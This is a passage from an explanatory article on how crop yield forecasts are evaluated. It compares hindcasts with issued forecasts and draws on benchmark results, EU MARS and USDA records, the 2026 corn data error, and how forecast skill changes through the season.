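| Wheat: trend | 18.3 | 0.03 | 0.73 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Wheat: LPJmL | 23.5 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Wheat: XGBoost | 16.7 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
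| Wheat: TabDPT | 15.9 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Wheat: time-series transformer | 19.5 | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The maize trend line's error of 25.4% is within 2.4 percentage points of the best model's, and its spatial correlation of 0.71 is about as high as any. But the trend lines' correlation with year-to-year changes in yield is negative for both crops. The maize trend line's error is low because it reproduces the lasting differences between regions.

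The better models contain only a little information about the season, and no anomaly correlation in the table reaches 0.2. The simulation has the largest errors for both crops but the best temporal and anomaly scores for wheat. It apparently responds to the weather in roughly the right direction but gets the level of yields wrong. For this reason, Kallenberg and colleagues suggest combining simulations with machine learning. They also suspect that the anomaly scores are weak partly because data on irrigation, varieties, pests and diseases are missing.

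In 26 of 36 maize countries and 21 of 27 wheat countries, the country's best data-driven model had a lower error than the best of the trend, the average and the simulation. The median reductions were 8.8% for maize and 11.9% for wheat. This comparison somewhat favours machine learning, because the best data-driven model is picked from 16 and its rival from only three, so the larger group has more chances to do well by luck. Both are also picked by their error on the five test harvests, which an agency would not have seen when choosing its model.

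### Why an average can score below zero

The trend line's negative correlations partly come from arithmetic. Suppose a region's yields are randomly one unit above or below a fixed level, and the forecast starts at that level and moves a little towards each new result, as a running average does. If the first test years are good, the forecast rises, while the remaining years are likely to be below the five-year mean. Over all possible five-year sequences, except the two in which every year is the same, the correlation between forecast and yield averages −0.58. Nothing in this region's past can predict its next yield, so the negative correlation does not mean the forecast is worse than a guess.

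The benchmark's trend baseline uses the regional average where there is no clear trend, so it probably has much of this problem. A walk-forward test therefore shares a fault with leave-one-year-out, although the mechanism differs. This also makes the trend line's temporal score easy to beat. For wheat, the time-series transformer's correlations of −0.05 and −0.01 both count as significant improvements on the trend, but neither would help anyone tell a good year from a bad one, so zero is a more useful comparison than the trend's score.

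The anomaly score subtracts the mean reported yield from the forecasts as well as from the reported yields, so a model that is 1 t/ha too high in one region every year still has that constant error in its anomalies. That error lowers the correlation even if the model ranks the seasons perfectly, which may be one reason most models do worse on anomalies than on the temporal score.

### What five test years can show

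A correlation calculated from n years differs from zero at the 5% level only if it exceeds

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t comes from a standard statistical table and is 3.18 for five years. The formula assumes that the years are independent and the yields roughly normally distributed.

| Test years | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation needed | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

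With five test years, a single region's correlation must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. A model with a true correlation of 0.6 could be quite useful and still fail this test most of the time. A model with no skill can also reach 0.6 by chance.

Nearby regions share their weather, so having thousands of them does not make up for having few seasons. The maize benchmark has up to 41,000 combinations of region and year, but each country contributes only five seasons. To allow for this, the researchers resampled whole countries, not regions, when they tested for significance. Their general finding that most models beat the trend line on year-to-year changes is therefore based on 36 and 27 countries. That number of countries gives it reasonable support, though neighbouring countries share droughts too. For any one country, the ranking of the models could easily change with another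 five years of data.

The best argument for leave-one-year-out is the larger sample. The South African record would provide 23 test years instead of five, and the correlation needed for statistical significance would fall to 0.41. For a model driven by rainfall and greenness, in a country without a yield trend, the larger sample probably matters more than keeping the years in order. If the model uses the calendar year or past yields, or if yields are rising, the Pakistani results suggest that leave-one-year-out can pick the wrong model, and more test years would not correct that.

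A forecaster can also lengthen a walk-forward test by starting it earlier. Asif and colleagues began theirs after eight years. The same start in South Africa would give 15 test years, but the first forecast would come from a model trained on only eight harvests. LeDuc had nearly 40 years of yields and monthly weather before the first test year. A satellite greenness record that begins in 2000 will not reach that length until about 2040.

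## The case for counting only forecasts issued at the time

A walk-forward test keeps later harvests out of the fitted model, but the people who build the test already know those harvests. Anyone who sets up a replay of South African maize today knows that 2015 and 2016 were drought years, and may pick a soil moisture index partly for that reason. An issued forecast avoids this problem because once an agency has published a figure in August, nobody can improve it in November with a better satellite product or different inputs. Bad results also stay on the record, whereas a researcher whose hindcast goes badly can change the model, run it again and publish only the last version.

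A hindcast also tests only the calculation, but users depend on the whole forecasting service. In a live season, a data feed may arrive late, an analyst may distrust the model's figure and change it, or staff may make a mistake, and the report still has to go out on its scheduled day. In October 2026, USDA discovered that it had calculated its September corn forecast with the wrong acreage weights in two states. Replaying the same method later with the right weights would not have revealed the mistake, although farmers and traders had used the faulty figure for four weeks.

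### Twenty-three years of EU forecasts

The Joint Research Centre has forecast national crop yields for the EU since 1993. It publishes the forecasts monthly during the growing season in the bulletin of its MARS (Monitoring Agricultural Resources) programme. By 2015 it had issued 19,980 yield forecasts, about 870 a year. Its researchers compared the forecasts for soft wheat, durum wheat, grain maize, rapeseed, sunflower, potatoes and sugar beet with the yields that member states reported. For 2006 to 2015, they scored the first forecast of each season, the forecast one month before harvest, and the last one, which they call the end-of-campaign forecast.

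Their main score was the mean absolute percentage error:

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |ŷ − y| / y

The mean absolute percentage error is usually lower than the relative root mean square error of the same forecasts because it doesn't square the errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it is about a fifth lower.

*In-season performance of European Union wheat forecasts during extreme impacts* gives the end-of-campaign results by country. France had the lowest median error across the crops, at 3.7%. For soft wheat, the error ranged from 3.1% in France (0.22 t/ha) to 21.1% in Portugal, with Bulgaria the median at 7.2%. Bulgaria and Portugal had the same average error of 0.38 t/ha, but it was a larger percentage in Portugal because farmers there harvest much less wheat per hectare.

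A MAPE of 7.2% corresponds to a relative error of roughly 9%, so the median country would just meet the looser of FAO's two limits, 10%. The forecasts did not meet FAO's other condition, that they have no systematic error, because they were generally too low. For soft wheat, rapeseed and sugar beet, they were systematically too low across all member states.

Within seasons, the errors did tend to become smaller and less spread out as harvest approached, most clearly for cereals, less for potatoes and sugar beet, and least for the oilseeds.

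The evidence for improvement from year to year is much weaker. The researchers took the median error across countries for each year and fitted a straight line through those medians. For the twelve older member states, errors fell significantly between 1993 and 2015 for rapeseed, potatoes and sugar beet, but not for the other four crops. For the enlarged EU of 27, they found no significant improvement in any crop between 2006 and 2015.

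The system may have improved while the seasons became harder to forecast, leaving its error unchanged. In the 1990s most European yields were rising steadily, and a forecaster could get close by extending the trend. Growth later slowed or stopped in several countries, and yields became more volatile. Calculating the error of a trend line for each year would help to separate the two effects, since skill relative to the trend can rise while the raw error stays level.

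Ten years is also a short time in which to detect progress. If the errors are independent and normal, the standard error of a root mean square error is about

RMSE / √(2n)

which is 22% of its value for ten seasons and 15% for 23. For a single country and crop, a system that had become a tenth more accurate would look much like one that had not changed. Pooling countries helps, but only to the extent that their errors are independent.

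### What the wheat forecasts rest on

Zachow, Aleksovska and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the added value of subseasonal weather forecasts* that MARS wheat forecasts from January to April rely mainly on yield trends or moving averages. *Translating large-scale climate variability into crop production forecast in Europe* says that early sugar beet forecasts are based purely on trends. Scoring the first forecast of a season therefore mostly tests a trend line, even if the centre also has satellites and crop simulations.

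The wheat forecast explicitly includes current growing conditions from May, when the crop reaches flowering and can no longer recover well from stress. Zachow and colleagues evaluated the archived May forecasts for 24 countries from 2007 to 2024. The centre had published these forecasts between the 9th and the 23rd of the month, about six to twelve weeks before harvest. R² was above zero in ten countries and highest in Poland, at 0.65.

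R² is a slightly harsh measure here because the null model, a simple average, would score −0.12 over 18 years. The forecast for a country just below zero may therefore have been no worse than that average. Even so, ten out of 24 is a modest result for the first forecast of the year that uses the state of the crop.

The May figures also involve a good deal of judgement. MARS analysts receive a ten-day weather forecast and decide whether to use it. An analyst may leave a yield forecast unchanged during a drought because rain is expected. According to Zachow and colleagues, MARS tends to be slow to lower a forecast while the crop could still recover, which can make its forecasts less accurate in a year such as 2016, when French wheat suffered an extreme loss. The archive holds the figures the analysts published each May, so their errors include the effects of these decisions.

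### How USDA makes its monthly corn forecast

USDA's statisticians issue a corn yield forecast every month from August to November. AgriNews' *USDA tweaks corn, soybean production estimates* (2026) and AgriNews' *USDA confirms lower corn yields* (2026) describe the procedure for September and November:

1. Interviewers survey farmers, mostly by telephone. They reached about 7,600 for the September 2026 forecast and 6,300 for November.
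2. In the states that usually grow about 75% of the crop, field staff place two plots at random in each selected field and return every month to repeat their counts.
3. USDA combines the counts with similar data from earlier years to project a "biological yield", and subtracts an average harvesting loss.
4. When the crop is mature, staff harvest and weigh the plots. After the farmer has harvested the field, they sample another plot to measure that year's actual loss.
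5. The Agricultural Statistics Board compares these results with satellite images, administrative data on crop area, the weather and past estimates, and sets the published figure.

This forecast has no single cut-off date. The September figure describes conditions on 1 September, the surveys ran from 25 August to 7 September, and USDA published the result on 11 September. If a researcher compares a weather-based model with this forecast and gives the model all data up to publication, the model has several days of weather data that the farmers had not seen when they answered.

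USDA also prints a reliability table in its crop reports. For each crop, USDA takes the forecasts made in the same month of the past 20 years, expresses their errors as percentages of the final estimates, and calculates the root mean square error. Multiplying this error by about 1.7 gives a 90% range. If the error were 4%, for example, a forecast of 16.0 billion bushels would have a 90% range of about 1.1 billion bushels either way.

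Few hindcast studies offer users anything so direct, but the table has weaknesses. It covers production forecasts, so its errors reflect crop area as well as yield. With only 20 errors, the root mean square is uncertain by about 16%. Using the table also means assuming that the coming season will resemble the past 20, and that errors made with older survey methods are still a guide to errors made with current methods.

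### Whether one revision predicts the next

A series of issued forecasts for the same harvest allows a further test. Write Fₜ for the forecast in month t and rₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ for the revision since the month before. If each forecast makes full use of what is known on its date, only fresh news can change it, and nobody can predict the next revision from the last. Economists check this by fitting a line to the revisions of many seasons:

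rₜ = α + β rₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where uₜ is the news. Both α and β should be zero. A positive α means that the forecasts tend to start too low and creep upwards. A positive β means that a cut tends to follow a cut and a rise a rise, which economists call smoothing.

Smoothing can arise from ordinary caution. Suppose the evidence in month t supports a forecast Gₜ, but the agency moves only part of the way from its previous figure:

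Fₜ = λ Fₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) Gₜ

Subtracting the same equation for the month before gives

rₜ = λ rₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)(Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁)

so β equals λ, the weight on the old forecast. A user who knows λ can undo the caution, because Gₜ = Fₜ + rₜ × λ/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.25, a cut of 6 bushels an acre implies that the evidence supported a cut of 8.

In *Are Revisions to USDA Crop Production Forecasts Smoothed?*, Isengildina, Irwin and Good (2006) found that revisions to USDA's corn and soybean production forecasts tended to continue in the same direction. The published figures were therefore less accurate than they could have been with the information USDA already had. A hindcast can also produce a forecast for every month, but its revisions come from a formula, so they can't be used to judge how cautious the people who approve the real forecasts are.

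### The 2026 corn season

USDA's forecasts for the 2026 US corn yield fell, rose and fell again. The table shows them in bushels per acre, first as USDA issued them and then with the corrected September figure.

| Published | As issued | Revision | With the correction | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 180.7 | | 180.7 | |
| 11 September | 178.5 | −2.2 | 178.8 | −1.9 |
| 9 October | 181.2 | +2.7 | 181.2 | +2.4 |
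| 10 November | 179.6 | −1.6 | 179.6 | −1.6 |

The national figures show no smoothing, but some of the states look different. According to the two AgriNews reports, the Illinois forecast fell from 212 bushels in August to 209, then 208, then 200. Indiana's fell from 206 to 200, did not change in October, and then fell to 195. Two pairs of successive revisions are far too few for a test, and Iowa's forecast rose from 216 to 219 in September and then did not change.

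After the jump in October raised questions about the September report, USDA corrected that report on 23 October and explained the cause the next day, according to The Farmer's Exchange's *Crop Report Revisions Show Why Accuracy Is Needed* (2026), an analysis by Faith Parum of the American Farm Bureau Federation. Farmers in Kansas and Nebraska grow corn both with and without irrigation. USDA calculates a state figure by weighting the counts from each kind of field by its share of the acreage, and in September it used the wrong weights.

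A small error in the weights can shift a state's forecast by several bushels an acre. If irrigated fields yielded 100 bushels an acre more than dry ones, understating their share of the land by five percentage points would lower the state's forecast yield by 5 bushels. Nebraska's error was that size, and correcting it raised the September forecast from 177 to 182 bushels an acre (about 11.1 to 11.4 t/ha). The Kansas forecast fell from 121 to 118. The two changes partly cancelled out, and forecast national production rose by only 28.4 million bushels, or 0.2%.

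USDA checked its October forecasts, which had already moved the market, and left them unchanged. On 9 October, traders expected a national yield of about 177.7 bushels an acre, USDA published 181.2, and December corn futures fell by 20.5 cents a bushel. The September error can explain only a little of that surprise. If the September figure had been 0.3 bushels higher and traders had raised their own estimates by the same amount, the gap would have shrunk only from 3.5 bushels to 3.2.

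The error mattered more for Nebraska, where the forecast appeared to rise by 11 bushels between September and October, but the true increase was 6. Parum argues that such revisions undermine trust in the data and may discourage farmers from answering the surveys on which the forecasts depend.

USDA has since added checks of the acreage weights and field-count calculations. It also planned to screen the November report with an in-house AI tool that it believes would have caught the September error, according to EconoTimes' *USDA Plans AI Check for November Crop Report After Corn Data Error* (2026).

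### Which version to score

USDA normally publishes its end-of-season corn yield in January. Suppose the 2026 figure is 179.6 bushels, the same as the November forecast. The September forecast would then be 1.1 bushels too low as issued, or 0.8 too low as corrected. In Nebraska, if the final yield matched October's 188 bushels, the September error would be 11 bushels as issued, or 6 as corrected.

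Anyone judging the service should use the first version. The corrected figure appeared two weeks after the October forecast had replaced September's, too late for anyone to base a decision on it. A researcher testing how well field counts predict yield in early September has good reason to prefer the corrected version, because the wrong weights had nothing to do with the plants. Either choice is sound if the researcher states it. The danger is that someone will download the September figure years later, get the corrected 178.8, and mistake it for the forecast farmers saw.

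The choice also affects the test for smoothing. A processing error of size e in one month adds e to that month's revision and subtracts e from the next, which lowers the estimated β. Uncorrected errors in an archive can therefore hide some of the smoothing that analysts' caution produces.

The 19,980 MARS forecasts include several monthly updates for each harvest, the last issued when much of the crop had already been harvested. Averaging them all would mix very different tasks, so the researchers were right to score the first, pre-harvest and final forecasts separately. Comparing two services requires the same care. *Choosing multiple linear regressions for weather-based crop yield prediction with ABSOLUT v1.2* compares a regression model for Germany with forecasts from MARS and the German statistical office. The model could produce a cereal forecast in early July, once the June weather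 data were available. The MARS bulletin used for comparison comes out at the end of July and the German office's estimate in early August. The official forecasters therefore had several more weeks of information, and the German office also had reports from farmers and travelling experts in the field.

### A model in place of a survey

Statistics Canada has trusted hindcasts more than most statistical agencies have. In 2016 it dropped its September farm survey and began publishing yields from a model it had developed with Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, the federal farm ministry.

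Chipanshi, Zhang and colleagues had laid out much of the evidence the year before in *Evaluation of the Integrated Canadian Crop Yield Forecaster (ICCYF) model* (2015). The team, two of whom worked at Statistics Canada, listed cost, the burden on farmers, late results and sampling error as drawbacks of surveys. Weather and satellite data, by contrast, cover all the cropland and are usually available within about a week.

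Their model takes daily temperature and rainfall from 330 weather stations and calculates how much water the soil holds and how far short this falls of what the crop needs. It also uses a weekly greenness index. A statistical procedure then selects the most useful inputs for each region and produces a central forecast and a range of likely yields.

The team compared the model with survey yields for 1987 to 2012. These are the national results, next to the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of past yields as a percentage of their mean:

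| Crop | MAPE of the model | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Spring wheat | 8% | 17% |
| Barley | 5% | 10% |
| Canola | 9% | 17% |

The model's error is about half the coefficient of variation, but the two are not quite comparable because the coefficient of variation uses squared deviations and the model's error uses absolute ones. If yields were normally distributed, always forecasting the average would give a MAPE of about 14% for wheat and canola and 8% for barley. The model's errors are 34 to 41% lower than that, which is still a useful gain. If yields rose over the period, a trend line would probably have been a harder benchmark to beat than the average.

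Results varied more at smaller scales. September forecasts for individual provinces had errors of 6 to 16%. In the regions used for the farm census, the model predicted yields better than the average yield did in 70% of cases for spring wheat and canola, but only 43% for barley. It did best where weather stations were dense and crops covered much of the land. Useful forecasts were available by mid-August, about a month before harvest and three to four months before the final survey results.

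Chipanshi and colleagues proposed the model as a complement to surveys, especially where surveys are impractical. To justify replacing a survey, the model's error should be compared with the September survey's error, both measured against final yields in the same years. The survey is a much harder baseline to beat than the past variability of yields, because farmers in September already know a lot about their crop.

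A model of this kind also cannot replace surveys altogether. Its coefficients come from past survey yields, and without new survey data nobody could refit it or check whether it still works. Still, if Statistics Canada had accepted only issued forecasts as evidence, it would have had to run the model alongside the survey for a decade or more before making the change.

### The hindcasters' reply

Hindcasters can point out that a record of issued forecasts often describes a system that no longer exists. USDA officials told farmers in September 2026 that they were changing how the department collects crop data, according to *Turning to Technology, USDA Leaders Want Fewer Surprises in Acreage, Yield Estimates* (Clayton, 2026). They plan to simplify survey forms and use more satellite data, and may use records from precision farming equipment. Each such improvement makes the 20-year error table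 a poorer description of the next forecast. The MARS record has the same problem because both the system and the crops changed during its 23 years.

Researchers can separate these effects in a replay by running an old model and a new one over the same seasons, so that any difference in error comes from the models and not from the weather. An issued record contains only one official forecast for each season, from whichever system was in use that year.

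Analysts' judgement also makes missed forecasts hard to diagnose, because the published number usually doesn't show whether the model was wrong or an analyst overruled a model that was right. Agencies could solve this cheaply by archiving the raw model output each month next to the final figure. Few outsiders can compare the two without such an archive, and the comparison matters to any agency deciding how much freedom to give its analysts.

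A study can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Zachow and colleagues treated the archived MARS forecasts as fixed and fitted a model to their errors (the reported yield minus the May forecast). They tested this correction by leaving out one year at a time. The archived forecasts record the analysts' judgement as it was at the time, and only the correction is a hindcast.

For a new model, the main obstacle is time. The live South African forecasts of 2024 provided one season. Suppose hindcasts put a model's relative error at 8%, but in live use it is really 12%. If the errors are independent and normal, and the 8% is taken as exact, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would reveal the discrepancy with these probabilities:

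| Seasons of issued forecasts | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting it | 43% | 62% | 83% |

Five seasons of issued forecasts would, more likely than not, be too few to show that a hindcast had understated the error by a third. An agency that issues forecasts for several countries far apart could find this out sooner, provided that its forecasts for them don't tend to have large errors in the same seasons.

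## How the cut-off date changes skill

For Algerian barley, the best model's national error was 22% with data up to the end of March and 13% when April's data were added. Switching models rarely makes as much difference. In several hindcasts, however, the error stops falling late in the season or even rises, despite the extra data.

### The best possible forecast

Let m(T) be the average yield over all seasons that look the same up to the cut-off date T. No other forecast based on those data has a smaller expected squared error. Call that error V(T). It is the variance in yield that the data up to T leave unexplained. For any later cut-off S,

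V(T) = V(S) + E[(m(S) − m(T))²]

where E stands for the expected value. The equation holds because the error that remains at S is uncorrelated with everything known at S, including the revision m(S) − m(T). A square can't be negative, so V can't rise as data accumulate. It falls by exactly the mean squared revision, which means that in weeks when the best forecast hardly moves, forecasters learn hardly anything.

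Suppose a region's yield is the sum of five independent influences. Early growth contributes a variance of 0.04 (t/ha)², flowering 0.25, grain filling 0.15 and the weather at harvest 0.04. Causes the forecaster never observes, such as pests, contribute the remaining 0.12.

| Data up to the end of | Variance left | Best error (t/ha) | Skill relative to the average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sowing | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0 |
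| Early growth | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Flowering | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Grain filling | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Harvest | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Waiting through early growth cuts the error by less than 0.03 t/ha, while waiting through flowering cuts it by a further 0.19.

A later cut-off date brings the forecast closer to the final yield on average, but not in every season. Poor weather at flowering may lower the forecast, and ideal weather during grain filling may then make up the loss. If these effects are normally distributed, adding the flowering data moves even the best possible forecast further from the final yield in 37% of seasons. *SPEAR-NeXT* (2026), which describes a model pre-trained on satellite data, plots successive forecasts for individual US states. Some start far from the final USDA yield and approach it later, but how close they get varies by crop and region.

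### Why a fitted model can get worse

A real forecaster has to estimate m(T) from a few past seasons. Every month of the season adds inputs, and each input needs a coefficient. For an ordinary linear regression with p inputs, fitted to n independent years, the expected squared error in a new year is

V(T) × (n + 1)(n − 2) / [n(n − p − 2)]

if the inputs and errors follow normal distributions. V(T) falls during the season but p grows, so the product can go either way. The table applies the formula to the invented region with 16 training years, the number in each Algerian hindcast. It assumes that the inputs for each stage capture that stage's whole effect. Errors are in t/ha.

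| Data up to the end of | Best possible | Two inputs per stage | Three inputs per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sowing | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Early growth | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flowering | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Grain filling | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Harvest | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Including the early-growth data makes the forecasts less accurate in both regressions. With three inputs per stage, such as rainfall, temperature and greenness, the forecast made at harvest is less accurate than using the average yield, because the model must estimate 12 slopes and an intercept from only 16 harvests. Operational systems limit this loss of accuracy by penalising large coefficients, dropping weak inputs or pooling data from several provinces.

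A forecaster can also ignore new data that don't help. Lee, Davenport and colleagues, in *Operational maize yield forecasts for Sub-Saharan Africa using Earth observation data*, built separate models for 18 successive ten-day cut-offs in 150 districts of Kenya, Somalia, Malawi and Burkina Faso. If a later model did worse than an earlier one in the first 70% of the years, they kept using the earlier one. This is sensible, but it makes the published skill curve smoother than a curve from the separately fitted models would have been, so it isn't evidence that every ten days of data helped.

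### When a crop's yield takes shape

Cereal yield is the number of grains per square metre multiplied by their average weight. Wheat sets the number of ears and the number of grains per ear before it flowers, and grain size depends mainly on what happens afterwards, according to *Reviewing the essential roles of remote phenotyping, GWAS and explainable AI*. *A ‘wiring diagram’ for sink strength traits impacting wheat yield potential* puts the most critical time between late booting, when the ear is swelling inside the leaf sheath, and flowering. In experiments, holding back growth before the stem began to lengthen did not change the number of grains. For maize, *The Physiological Mechanisms and Hurdles of Efficient Water–Nitrogen Utilization in Maize Production* dates the critical period from ear formation until the silks emerge. Weather in the first weeks is therefore a poor guide to wheat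 yield unless it kills plants or leaves the soil short of water for later.

Lecerf, Ceglar and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the information in crop model and meteorological indicators*, examined how the relationship between indicators and crop yields in the EU changes through the season. They removed the trend from national yields for 168 combinations of country and crop from 1988 to 2015. For every ten days of the season, they then related the detrended yields to one indicator at a time. Some indicators came from WOFOST, the crop growth simulation in the MARS system, and others were 30-day weather totals.

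In countries where most maize is rainfed, simulated biomass explained 61% of the variance in yield about 80 days before harvest. Before flowering, soil moisture was a weaker predictor. For soft wheat, the figure was 41%, and it was not reached until a month before harvest.

Around flowering, the weather totals predicted maize yields almost as well as the simulation did, but later in the summer they lost much of their predictive value because the 30-day window no longer covered flowering. In late August, simulated biomass still reflects a July drought because the simulated plants never recover the lost growth. The rule that the best error can't rise as the cut-off moves later assumes that the forecaster keeps the earlier data, and a moving window discards them.

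These percentages describe how well the indicators fit past yields, so live forecasts would do worse. Lecerf and colleagues chose the best of eight simulated indicators for each country and scored it on the same 28 years. An indicator unrelated to yield would explain more than 14% of the variance in 28 yields one time in 20. With eight such indicators, all independent, the chance that at least one does so is 34%, and choosing the date as well raises that chance. This selection probably inflates the percentages more than it distorts their timing.

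Even data from late in the season add little skill if the model leaves out the processes that link them to yield. In Ireland, the UK and the Netherlands, for example, wet soil went with poor wheat yields, but the simulation omits the likely causes, which include disease, flattened crops and nitrogen washed out of the soil. At any cut-off date, these losses remain part of the variance the model doesn't explain, even though the rain that led to them is on record.

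In the African maize hindcasts, skill rose quickly until about 20 days after the vegetative period, then slowly. Lee and colleagues set the vegetative period at 60 days from the start of the season. When the rise slowed, R² averaged 0.55 in Kenya and Burkina Faso and between 0.65 and 0.74 in Somalia and Malawi. Those values are probably too high, because the researchers chose the inputs using all the years, including the test years.

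For rice in Sierra Leone, the main predictor is early-season rainfall, which is known months before harvest. Adding satellite climate data cut the forecast error by a third, according to *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings*, though the test covered only seven harvests.

### Algerian cereals, month by month

Meroni and colleagues' hindcasts for Algeria show how skill changes as the cut-off date moves from sowing to harvest. Farmers there sow in October and November and harvest between May and July. They irrigate only 3% of the cereal land, so yields depend heavily on rain. In satellite data, the average season runs from mid-November to mid-June.

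For each of the eight monthly cut-offs, the researchers ran a new search. They tried six combinations of greenness and weather data with six machine-learning methods, with and without automatic selection of inputs, and with and without a label for the province. The winner was the set-up with the lowest average error by province. Its relative errors, in per cent, were as follows:

| Forecast at the start of | Barley, province | Barley, national | Soft wheat, province | Soft wheat, national | Durum wheat, province | Durum wheat, national |
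|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4 | 21.7 | 32.8 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 16.9 |
| May | 30.3 | 13.1 | 29.6 | 13.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| June | 30.2 | 14.7 | 29.4 | 10.6 | 25.9 | 14.1 |
| July | 31.2 | 16.6 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 25.9 | 14.1 |
| Null model, any month | 44.2 | 32.0 | 39.8 | 28.0 | 33.8 | 24.1 |

The December and January forecasts beat the null model only by a small margin. Through March, when half the season had passed, the null model performed about as well as the best machine-learning model under the researchers' test for differences large enough to matter in practice. Forecast errors fell sharply by early May, just before harvesting began, and later forecasts were little better at province level.

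The national barley forecast's error rose from 13.1% in May to 16.6% in July, and its skill relative to the null model fell from 0.83 to 0.73. Meroni and colleagues had chosen the models by their province errors, which hardly changed. The national error also depends on whether the province forecasts miss in the same direction in the same year, which the selection did not control. The selected method also changed from month to month. With 17 seasons, a root mean square error is uncertain by about 17%, so part of the rise may be chance. The weather in May and June may still help forecast barley, since over the same months the national error for soft wheat fell from 13.5% to 10.2%.

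The durum wheat errors stopped changing because the model stopped using new data. When fitted to all the years, it kept only one month's greenness, although six months were available in May and eight in July. The peak-greenness baseline also had identical errors in May, June and July, presumably because the crops had passed their greenest point by the end of April. In April, this baseline's national error for durum wheat was 16.8%, compared with 16.9% for the winning machine-learning model.

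Weather data helped mainly early in the season. Later, the greenness index reflected much of the earlier weather, and models using greenness alone improved while models using weather alone did not. From May onwards, the best models for barley and soft wheat still used both.

A later cut-off date can affect the error in bad years differently from the average error. In the quarter of years with the lowest yields, the national barley error fell from 26.6% in April to 13.4% in May, then rose to 20.2% by July. For durum wheat, adding April's data lowered the overall error but raised the error in bad years from 16.6% to 18.3%. The bad-year figures come from only about four seasons.

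### Brazilian soybeans

In *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting*, Mello, Kumar and Sperandio Nascimento (2026) made six hindcasts for each of 20 seasons, from 2001/02 to 2020/21, leaving out one season at a time. Each season's first hindcast used only September's weather, and the last used September to February. Their transformer model also received the year and a label for the soil and climate region. The baseline was the mean of the previous five national yields.

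They measure improvement by the ratio of root mean square errors, which gives lower figures than a ratio of squared errors. The third column below shows their results converted to skill as defined earlier, and the last column compares the forecasts with a stronger baseline.

| Weather up to the end of | Error (kg/ha) | Skill relative to the five-year mean | Skill relative to the five-year mean without its lag |
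|---|---|---|---|
| September | 251 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| October | 278 | 0.06 | −0.33 |
| November | 219 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| December | 220 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| January | 173 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| February | 146 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The October forecast was worse than September's, and December's was no better than November's, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as monotonic. Deviations of this size are unsurprising with only 20 seasons of results and ten more weather inputs each month.

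September's skill of 0.24 is odd for a forecast that has seen one month of weather at the very start of the season. Much of it probably comes from the trend. Brazilian soybean yields rose over the period, so the mean of the last five years was too low by 152 kg/ha on average. Without that lag, the baseline's error would have been about

√(285² − 152²) = 241 kg/ha

instead of 285. Both early forecasts do worse than that. Since the model is given the year, leave-one-year-out also lets it interpolate the trend. When Mello and colleagues analysed what drove the full-season model's predictions, the year accounted for about 72% of the total importance and the weather for 19%. The corrected baseline is slightly generous, because nobody knew the average lag in advance. Even so, the January and February forecasts beat it clearly, so by then the model was learning something from the weather.

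The February forecast has a low error, but according to Mello and colleagues, the national harvest is largely over by then. The January forecast, with an error of 173 kg/ha, is more relevant to anyone who needs a warning.

### How much a mid-season forecast loses

The CY-Bench walk-forward benchmark also includes forecasts made with half the season's data. Kallenberg and colleagues conclude from them that useful forecasts are possible by mid-season, several months before harvest. The table shows the median results across countries at the end of the season and the median gains from the second half.

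| Crop and model | Relative error at season's end (%) | Improvement since mid-season (points) | Temporal correlation at season's end | Gain since mid-season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize: random forest | 24.8 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Maize: TabICL | 24.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Maize: transformer | 23.0 | −0.1 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Wheat: XGBoost | 16.7 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Wheat: TabDPT | 15.9 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
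| Wheat: time-series transformer | 19.5 | 1.1 | −0.05 | 0.11 |

The errors barely change, but this is weak evidence that the season is mostly decided by its midpoint, because the overall error mostly reflects lasting differences between regions, which are available to a model from the first day of the season. A forecast whose correlation with a region's yearly yields is r can remove at most a share r² of their variance. For TabICL, with r at 0.33, that is 11%, which lowers the root mean square error by less than 6%. If TabICL's mid-season forecast had contained no information about the season, its overall error would have been about 25.6% instead of 24.2%. A loss of 0.4 points is small compared with the overall error, but not compared with the 1.4 points that information about the season removed from it.

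Temporal correlation, by contrast, rises considerably in the second half of the season relative to its final level. TabICL's median gain is 0.12 and its final median is 0.33, while TabDPT's are 0.13 and 0.22. The mid-season medians have to be calculated from the mid-season scores. Subtracting TabICL's gain from its final median gives 0.21, but that may not be its mid-season median, because the median gain across countries can differ from the change in the median. For example, if the correlation rises from 0.0 to 0.1 in one country, from 0.2 to 0.5 in a second and from 0.6 to 0.7 in a third, the median gain is 0.1, but the median correlation rises by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5.

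Crop physiology also makes it unlikely that yield is settled by mid-season. Kallenberg and colleagues note in the CY-Bench dataset paper that mid-season is typically when a crop passes from vegetative to reproductive growth. Flowering and grain filling, usually the stages most sensitive to the weather, are then mostly still to come. The best possible forecast should therefore improve a good deal after mid-season. If fitted models don't improve, the more likely reason is that they get little out of the later data. The benchmark team suggests one cause is that late satellite data are harder to use, because greenness fades as crops ripen and the timing varies from year to year. The comparison has no mid-season version of the LPJmL simulation, which had the best year-to-year scores for wheat.

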